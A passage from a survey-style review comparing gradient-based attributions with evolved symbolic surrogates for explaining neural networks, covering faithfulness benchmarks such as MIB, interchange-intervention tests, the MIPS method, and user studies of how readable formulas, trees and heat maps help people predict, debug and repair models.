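Other researchers change the backward pass. GIM, which *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) tested on MIB, adjusts how gradients pass through attention. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with RelP, another modified backward pass. Arora and colleagues' learned scores did significantly better on MIB than the baselines they tuned, including GIM.

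These benchmarks rank parts of a network, but a part's rank does not show what that part computes. An evolved formula is a hypothesis about what is computed, though a formula for the whole network does not identify internal parts to rank. Progress on MIB is therefore little evidence of whether gradients or surrogates give more faithful explanations.

### The few direct comparisons

Very few studies test an evolved surrogate and a gradient-based method on the same trained network. The closest is an experiment by Abroshan and colleagues, who repeated a design Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar used in 2019. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on each of three artificial datasets. Each dataset had ten inputs, of which only two, four or five mattered. Each explanation method ranked the inputs for 1,000 data points.

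The comparison included DeepLIFT, which is closely related to the gradient methods. DeepLIFT works backward through the network and compares each activation with its value for a reference input. The other methods were SHAP, LIME, L2X (which trains a second network to select important inputs) and three further symbolic methods.

The evolved surrogate was the best at ranking the relevant inputs on the first dataset and among the best on the second. On the third, where different inputs matter in different cases, it did about as well as the other symbolic methods, and SHAP did better.

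This is weak evidence about faithfulness because the researchers scored each ranking against the inputs that mattered in the data. If a network had learned to rely on an irrelevant input, a faithful method would rank that input highly and lose points. The comparison also used only part of the information in the surrogate formula, because Abroshan and colleagues reduced the formula to a list of importance scores by taking its derivatives at each point.

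Another of their results shows why performance on the data is a poor guide to a surrogate's faithfulness. They fitted a surrogate to a support vector machine trained on measurements of yachts. The surrogate had an R² of 0.967 with the model's predictions. On the true values, it scored 0.829 and the model scored 0.781, because the surrogate did not reproduce some of the model's errors.

Aldeia and de França tested how well importance scores work on different types of model. They generated data from each of 100 physics equations and fitted ten kinds of model, including neural networks and formulas from two symbolic regression programs. They applied several explanation methods and compared the resulting scores with those for the true equation. Two of the methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients, use derivatives.

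The evolved formulas gave the scores closest to the truth with every method except LIME. Integrated gradients was unstable on models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps. But the formulas were fitted to the data rather than to the networks, so the study shows that a good formula makes gradients more informative about the data. It does not compare a network's gradients with a surrogate of that network.

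A harder problem in the same study shows that even exact gradients can mislead when the fitted formula is wrong. The true equation was 6.87 + 11 cos(7.23x³), and the data included four irrelevant variables. One of the fitted formulas was a sum of nine cosines that used all five variables. At some points, the importance computed from its derivatives was zero for x and large for irrelevant variables.

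Other studies compare evolved explanations only with gradient-free methods, or measure something else. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (2020) evolved formulas around single inputs and found that these formulas matched the original model at least as well as LIME and a decision tree did. *What's inside the black-box?* (Evans, Xue and Zhang, 2019) evolved single trees to represent models as large as 200-layer networks. The trees were far simpler than existing alternatives and reproduced the models' predictions about as well. Importance scores cannot be compared this way because they do not produce predictions on their own.

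None of these studies changes a network's internals and checks which explanation better predicted the result, so the evidence doesn't show that either approach is generally more faithful.

### Tests that both approaches can take

In a fair test, we derive a prediction from each explanation before changing the network or its input. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂, but x₂ was always 1.5 times x₁ in the recorded data. A preliminary step might drop x₂ as redundant, and the search would return 1.5x₁², which fits every record. The table compares this formula with the correct one and with two readings of the gradients at (2, 3). The first extrapolates linearly from the plain gradient. The second treats integrated-gradients scores as separate contributions that grow in proportion to their inputs.

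| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | x₁x₂ | 1.5x₁² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2.1, 3) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.15 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 24 |

The second row tests a small intervention, the next three remove one or both inputs, and the last uses a new input. The plain gradient works for the small change and each single removal but fails when both inputs change. The wrong formula passes when x₁ is set to zero but fails when x₂ is, so passing one removal test is not enough to confirm an explanation.

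Removing an input is harder than setting a number to zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* warns that common removal tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness. For example, a gray patch in an image may confuse a network just because the network never saw such patches in training. MIB reduces this problem by replacing activations with values that the network produces for another input.

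Researchers can remove a component from a network, but a formula for the whole network may have nothing that corresponds to that component. *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, for example, changed the inputs of both the route planner and its surrogate, but removed programs only from the surrogate. It therefore describes surrogates as explaining behavior rather than mechanism. To explain the mechanism, a researcher has to propose which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the program.

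The second half of MIB tests such proposals with interchange interventions. Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers and stores the carried digit in a variable. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If a researcher runs the program on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to 0, it returns 32 instead of 42. The researcher then runs the language model on 17 + 25 and replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from its run on 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, the result supports the program.

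Mueller and colleagues tested this carrying procedure with several ways of locating the variable. In the best layer, the model's answer matched the program's in 65 percent of cases for Llama-3.1 and 44 percent for Gemma-2. For easy science questions, they tested a program that first finds the position of the correct choice and then retrieves its letter. The position variable matched in up to 84 percent of cases for Llama and 88 percent for Gemma. The lower figures for addition may mean that the models do not carry digits this way, or that the methods failed to find where the models store the carry.

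The researchers wrote these programs by hand, but the same test could apply to an evolved program with internal variables. It could also apply to attribution patching, which would predict how much the answer changes when the researcher copies the activations. A good result would not prove that the program is the only possible explanation, since two different algorithms for XOR passed similar intervention tests in a small network.

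### Simplifying the network before the search

A search can also start from a network's internal states instead of its outputs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed a method called MIPS that does this for recurrent networks, which update a hidden state h with each new item in a sequence:

hᵢ = F(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
yᵢ = G(hᵢ)

where xᵢ is the current item and yᵢ the output. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network does. The hidden state, like the messages in the graph networks, has no fixed coordinates, so MIPS can transform it with a matrix and adjust the weights to keep all the outputs the same.

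After this, MIPS looks for groups of hidden states that it can label with bits or whole numbers. A network that added binary numbers produced 10,000 hidden states in four tight clusters, which represent two bits. MIPS lists how each input moves the network from one cluster to another and searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the list. For binary addition, it found this program:

```
a = 0, b = 0
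for each pair of bits c, d:
    next a = b XOR c XOR d
    next b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
    output the new a
```

The variable b is the carry, so the program adds the way people do on paper. Unlike a program fitted only to the final sums, it is also a hypothesis about the network's internal states. Copying in a hidden state from a run with a different carry should change the next output bit as the program predicts, unless the network also uses small differences within a cluster. The program does not describe how the layers inside F calculate the next state.

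The simplification step makes the programs MIPS produces much easier to read. For a network that returned the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without simplification produced a program that starts from constants such as 198 and 483 and mixes five variables at every step. With simplification, the variables hold the last five numbers and the program adds them up. Both programs give the same outputs, and each uses a valid set of coordinates for the same hidden state.

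MIPS found a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which received only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison dates from January 2024, and current language models are far stronger. It also measured whether a program does the task, not whether it describes the network.

Some failures came from noise that put a few wrong entries in the list of transitions, so no short formula matched the list exactly. Others came from networks that stored continuous quantities instead of bits or whole numbers, for example when finding the most frequent number in a sequence. The method also benefited from selecting small networks that were easy to explain, while someone studying an existing system has to take the network as it is.

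MIPS does not use evolution. When a relationship between whole numbers is not linear, it tries formulas by brute force. Genetic programming could replace this brute-force search and, by scoring partial matches, tolerate a few wrong entries. It could also help label the clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning bits to them, and there are 24 ways for two bits but about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

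## Usefulness to people

A faithful explanation doesn't help people who cannot apply it. Its usefulness also depends on their task. Researchers can measure how well an explanation helps people with at least four tasks: predicting what the target will do, finding a fault in it, repairing the fault, and forming a hypothesis worth testing. Success at one task is little evidence of success at another.

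### Predicting what the target will do

A reader can put numbers into a formula, or follow a program's branches, and get a prediction for any input. A heat map shows which parts of one input mattered, so the reader has to guess how the target will treat the next input. But a formula has this advantage only if people can calculate its result correctly.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested how well people understand formulas with an online survey that drew 334 responses, mainly from university departments and social media. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas and rated their confidence in each answer. Some questions asked for an output, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (about −41). Others asked how a formula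 behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined.

The researchers grouped the 2,672 answers by the features of the formulas. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. They then fitted a simple measure of readability to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the number of nodes and n₁ the number of operations. n₂ is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as cosines and square roots, and n₃ is the number of times one of these directly contains another. By this measure, x·x + x scores 77.1, and adding the dead code (x − x)·x lowers the score only to 74.4. With its nested cosines, cos(cos(2.19m)) scores 65.3, about the same as a purely arithmetic formula with 31 nodes. Halstead effort ranks the expression with dead code and the nested cosines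 the other way around.

The measure explained only about half of the variation between groups, and its average error was 26 percent. It also doesn't account for what the variables stand for, because the formulas in the survey had no real-world subject. Virgolin and colleagues then used it in place of node count in an evolutionary search on 13 datasets. At comparable points on the Pareto front, this search produced formulas at least as accurate as those from a search that minimized size. The researchers call these formulas "arguably" more interpretable, but a test with new readers could support a stronger claim.

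Researchers have tested programs and trees more directly. For *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) recruited 231 people online to predict the actions of a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched four short clips and chose what the car would do next. They then repeated the task with a description of the car's policy as a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, template-generated text or simplified text. All four descriptions came from the same tree, so they differed only in format.

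In the researchers' regression, people with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text. On a score from −8 to 8 that also accounted for confidence and for answers before the explanation, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either. Asking people which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it. No group repeated the task without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from practice.

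Other studies of this kind are smaller or harder to interpret:

- In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants traced the decisions of a tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network that balance a pole on a cart. They rated the tree and the list as more interpretable and finished sooner with them. The reported results cover ratings and time but not how many decisions participants got right.
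- *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a "minimal" experiment in which people chose between two steering angles after reading a logic program extracted from a robot's network. They did better than chance, but they also saw the robot's camera image, which could have given away some of the answers.
- Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, asked 50 people to follow a decision tree distilled from an agent that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The published tree begins with a test on feature 13, but the four questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12. There was also no comparison with another kind of explanation, so the study is weak evidence that trees help.

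Because studies with people are expensive, Kohler and colleagues proposed two substitute measures. They wrote out every operation of each policy as plain Python, then measured how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. They used time as a proxy for the work of tracing one decision, and size as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. On classic control tasks, trees were faster than neural networks because a single decision follows only one path through the tree, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

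The result for time agrees with earlier user studies that favored trees, but Kohler and colleagues did not test readers. Their measures would also need care with evolved formulas, because a computer evaluates nested cosines almost instantly but people find them hard. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) instead uses a language model to score each candidate formula's interpretability from 0 to 1. These scores also need checking against human readers.

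Tests of heat maps have had mixed results. In 2020, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues showed one group of participants an image classifier's decisions with heat maps and another group the same decisions without them. The maps, made with a method related to gradient times input, helped people notice some of the features the classifier responded to but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. Julien Colin and colleagues later found in experiments with 1,150 people that the benefit varied widely among three image tasks. None of these experiments compared heat maps with formulas or trees on the same target.

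### Finding a fault

An explanation is most valuable for finding faults when it reveals one nobody suspected. In Qian and colleagues' work, the tree for one Ms. Pac-Man agent consisted of a single leaf, because the agent had made the same move in all 173,506 recorded steps. The tree made this obvious. The agent's importance scores were close to zero for every feature, which is correct but easier to misread. Counting the agent's moves would have revealed the fault without any explanation.

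Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find a less obvious fault. They trained image classifiers on data in which an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, marked one of the classes. The classifiers relied on the cue. For example, adding the tag to other images usually switched their answer to the marked class.

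In their user study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers, some flawed in this way and some sound. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible irrelevant cues. Participants saw either the classifier's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad is a heat map that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the output. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median answer to whether participants would recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

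| Classifier and group | SmoothGrad | TCAV | Training images | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, not told of cues | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Flawed, not told of cues | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sound, told of cues | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flawed, told of cues | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led uninformed participants to reject the flawed classifier, and that only TCAV led informed ones to do so. The heat maps may have had some effect, since people who saw them rated the flawed classifier one point lower than the sound one. But their rating of 3 for the flawed classifier is neutral, and a hospital would need a clearer warning.

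Part of the difficulty came from the maps. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For dog images containing a tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 for the flawed classifier and 0.73 for the sound one. The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it, so a careful reader could easily have concluded that the sound classifier relied on the tag. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the heat map methods reliably showed that the classifier depended on it.

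*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more favorable conclusion that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing different types of methods. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but people may still overlook that information.

Readable formulas can also fail to help people. In experiments first reported in 2018, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some participants could see the formula's terms, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw a formula with few terms were better at predicting its output. However, people who could see the terms were worse at noticing when the formula had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The task differed from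 the one in Adebayo and colleagues' study, so the two results do not show which kind of explanation is better for finding faults.

### Repairing the fault

A person can edit a program directly, as researchers did when they added rules to the surrogate of a route planner. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that turns a trained agent into a tree program whose conditions combine meaningful quantities, so that a user can change a condition that leads to unwanted behavior. The user can then run the edited program in place of the agent, but the edit does not fix the original network.

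Shortening a program by hand can remove something important. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) delete the branches that an agent's tree uses least, but note that some rarely used branches are crucial for a high reward. Their method therefore reruns the tree after each proposed cut and keeps the cut only if the reward stays high enough. It also records every accepted change, so a reviewer can see what was lost in each simplification. Someone editing an evolved program could use the same procedure.

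Gradient explanations give people less to edit, but they can help repair the network. If a heat map highlights a hospital tag, a researcher can cover the tag in the training images and retrain the network. In a method that Andrew Ross and colleagues published in 2017, a person marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalizes large gradients there. The person has to know what is irrelevant, so the method does not help with a cue that nobody has noticed.

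### Forming a hypothesis worth testing

A formula can suggest a specific relationship from which a researcher can derive predictions. For example, the evolved programs for human learning led to the prediction that earlier rewards make people more likely to switch, and the data supported it. Importance scores usually suggest only which variables to investigate. Attribution graphs can also suggest an intermediate step, such as a language model identifying Texas before answering Austin.

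Whether a formula suggests anything worthwhile depends on its subject, so symbolic regression researchers have turned to experts. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023) describes a 2022 competition in which one task was to forecast key indicators of the COVID-19 pandemic, and an expert in the field judged how interpretable the submitted formulas were. Cava Lab's *SRBench++* (2024) made expert judging part of a benchmark. An expert can recognize that a term is impossible or matches a known process, which can't be determined by counting a formula's nodes.

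Expert judging also has weaknesses. One expert's ratings cannot show whether other experts would agree, and experts may prefer formulas that resemble what they already believe, so a correct but surprising formula could get a low rating. A more informative test would have experts derive predictions from each formula and count how many hold on new data. In medicine, where doctors might learn something from a readable formula, *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* describes the value of symbolic regression over other machine learning as still unproven.

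### When a readable explanation misleads

Even a short formula may require specialist knowledge. A reader who doesn't know what implied volatility is will learn little from the option-hedging correction σ(eᵐ − 2.949). Familiarity with the notation matters too. Only 46 of Tambwekar and Gombolay's 231 participants had any computer science experience. One participant called the program "functionally useless", and another said it had made them doubt a choice they had already made. People with more experience did relatively better with programs and trees than with text.

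Misleading variable names suggest meaning that the code lacks, and a language model's verbal summary can add more. For such summaries, Qian and colleagues prompted the model to translate a tree's numerical logic into "a domain-specific reason". The Ms. Pac-Man features have no known meaning, so any such reason would be a guess. Researchers could measure the effect of names by asking readers to predict a program's output, giving some the original program and others a version with neutral names.

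People can also trust a clear rule more than they should. Ringer and Tokic reduced one tree for landing a simulated spacecraft from 1,024 leaves to 32. The small tree kept 78 percent of the original network's reward, compared with 90 percent for the large one. These figures don't measure how often either tree made the same decisions as the network. Ringer and Tokic say a larger tree might be more readable than a smaller one if its conditions are easier to understand, and they call for controlled user studies.

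Readers may not see the rule that researchers tested. Qian and colleagues print only three levels of decisions in their trees for legibility, but the fidelity and rewards they report are for the full trees. Someone who sees the short tree with the high score will trust the short tree too much. The safest practice is to measure fidelity for the exact version that people will read.

For images, there may be no short formula over the raw inputs at all. The Ms. Pac-Man agent receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and no single pixel has a fixed meaning. Qian and colleagues therefore had a network compress the frames into 16 features before they built the tree. One of its rules is:

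if F₁₃ > 0.81, F₇ ≤ 1.97 and F₁₁ ≤ 20.08, take action 7

A reader can follow this rule perfectly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. But in a task where the inputs are physical quantities, the same method produced a rule that makes sense to anyone who can picture a spacecraft. It fires the main engine when the craft is falling fast enough and not rotating too fast in one direction.

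Another solution is to describe the image as a list of objects and their positions. When Kohler and colleagues did this for Atari games, some fairly simple policies could play Pong, which takes 20 numbers to describe, but none of their simple policies solved Seaquest, which takes 180. Heat maps need no list of objects and can be laid over the original image, but they show only where the network was sensitive, not what it recognized there.

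A more structured vocabulary may help people understand language models. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a model's internal features in a small formal language instead of ordinary sentences. In a user study, the researchers examined how this format affected understanding by having 24 experts work with descriptions of 12 features. The sample was deliberately small, and the descriptions cover single features rather than the model's behavior as a whole.

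### Letting people steer the search

People can compare the candidates a search produces and influence what it tries next. *rEGGression* (2025) is an interactive tool for exploring the formulas that symbolic regression has produced. People can use it to look beyond the formula an automatic rule selects, for example to look for an equally accurate one with more familiar terms.

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets users intervene while a language model is evolving programs. The interface draws the programs as a tree, colors them by score and marks those that improved sharply on their parents. Users can write advice for a program's next revision, merge two programs, or ban a program from becoming a parent. They can also pause the search or advance it one program at a time. A chat assistant explains the code and attaches notes to individual lines.

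One of the researchers used the system for about 16 hours over seven days on a network-routing problem. After the search had produced 92 programs, the researcher noticed that the best ones ran for at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. The researcher's advice to keep searching until just before the limit raised the best score from about 44,000 to 44,500, and merging in another program's approach raised it to 45,000. The final best score was 45,800. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the researcher's advice, because there was no matching unattended search for comparison.

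Liang and colleagues also compared EvoMaestro with the web interface of ShinkaEvolve in a study of 12 people. Each person used each system for 25 minutes to identify promising programs, describe their strategies and propose changes. Participants rated how well each system helped them understand the search on a seven-point scale, giving EvoMaestro a median of 6 and ShinkaEvolve a median of 5. They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro, but not significantly less effort or greater success at the tasks.

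These ratings are encouraging for the interface, but they come from a small group, three of whom had taken part in the interviews that shaped the design. The study did not measure whether people understood the programs correctly or whether their advice led to better programs. The chat assistant was the highest-rated feature, but Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations may be plausible but wrong. Users are most likely to miss such errors in subjects they know little about, where they also depend most on the assistant.

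The tasks in this study were optimization problems with a clear score. Steering a search meant to explain a trained system is riskier, because a user who believes that the network follows a certain rule can keep suggesting that rule and banning its rivals until the search returns it. Running some searches without human advice, and comparing all the results on inputs the user has never seen, would show whether the advice improved the explanation or only made it match what the user already believed.
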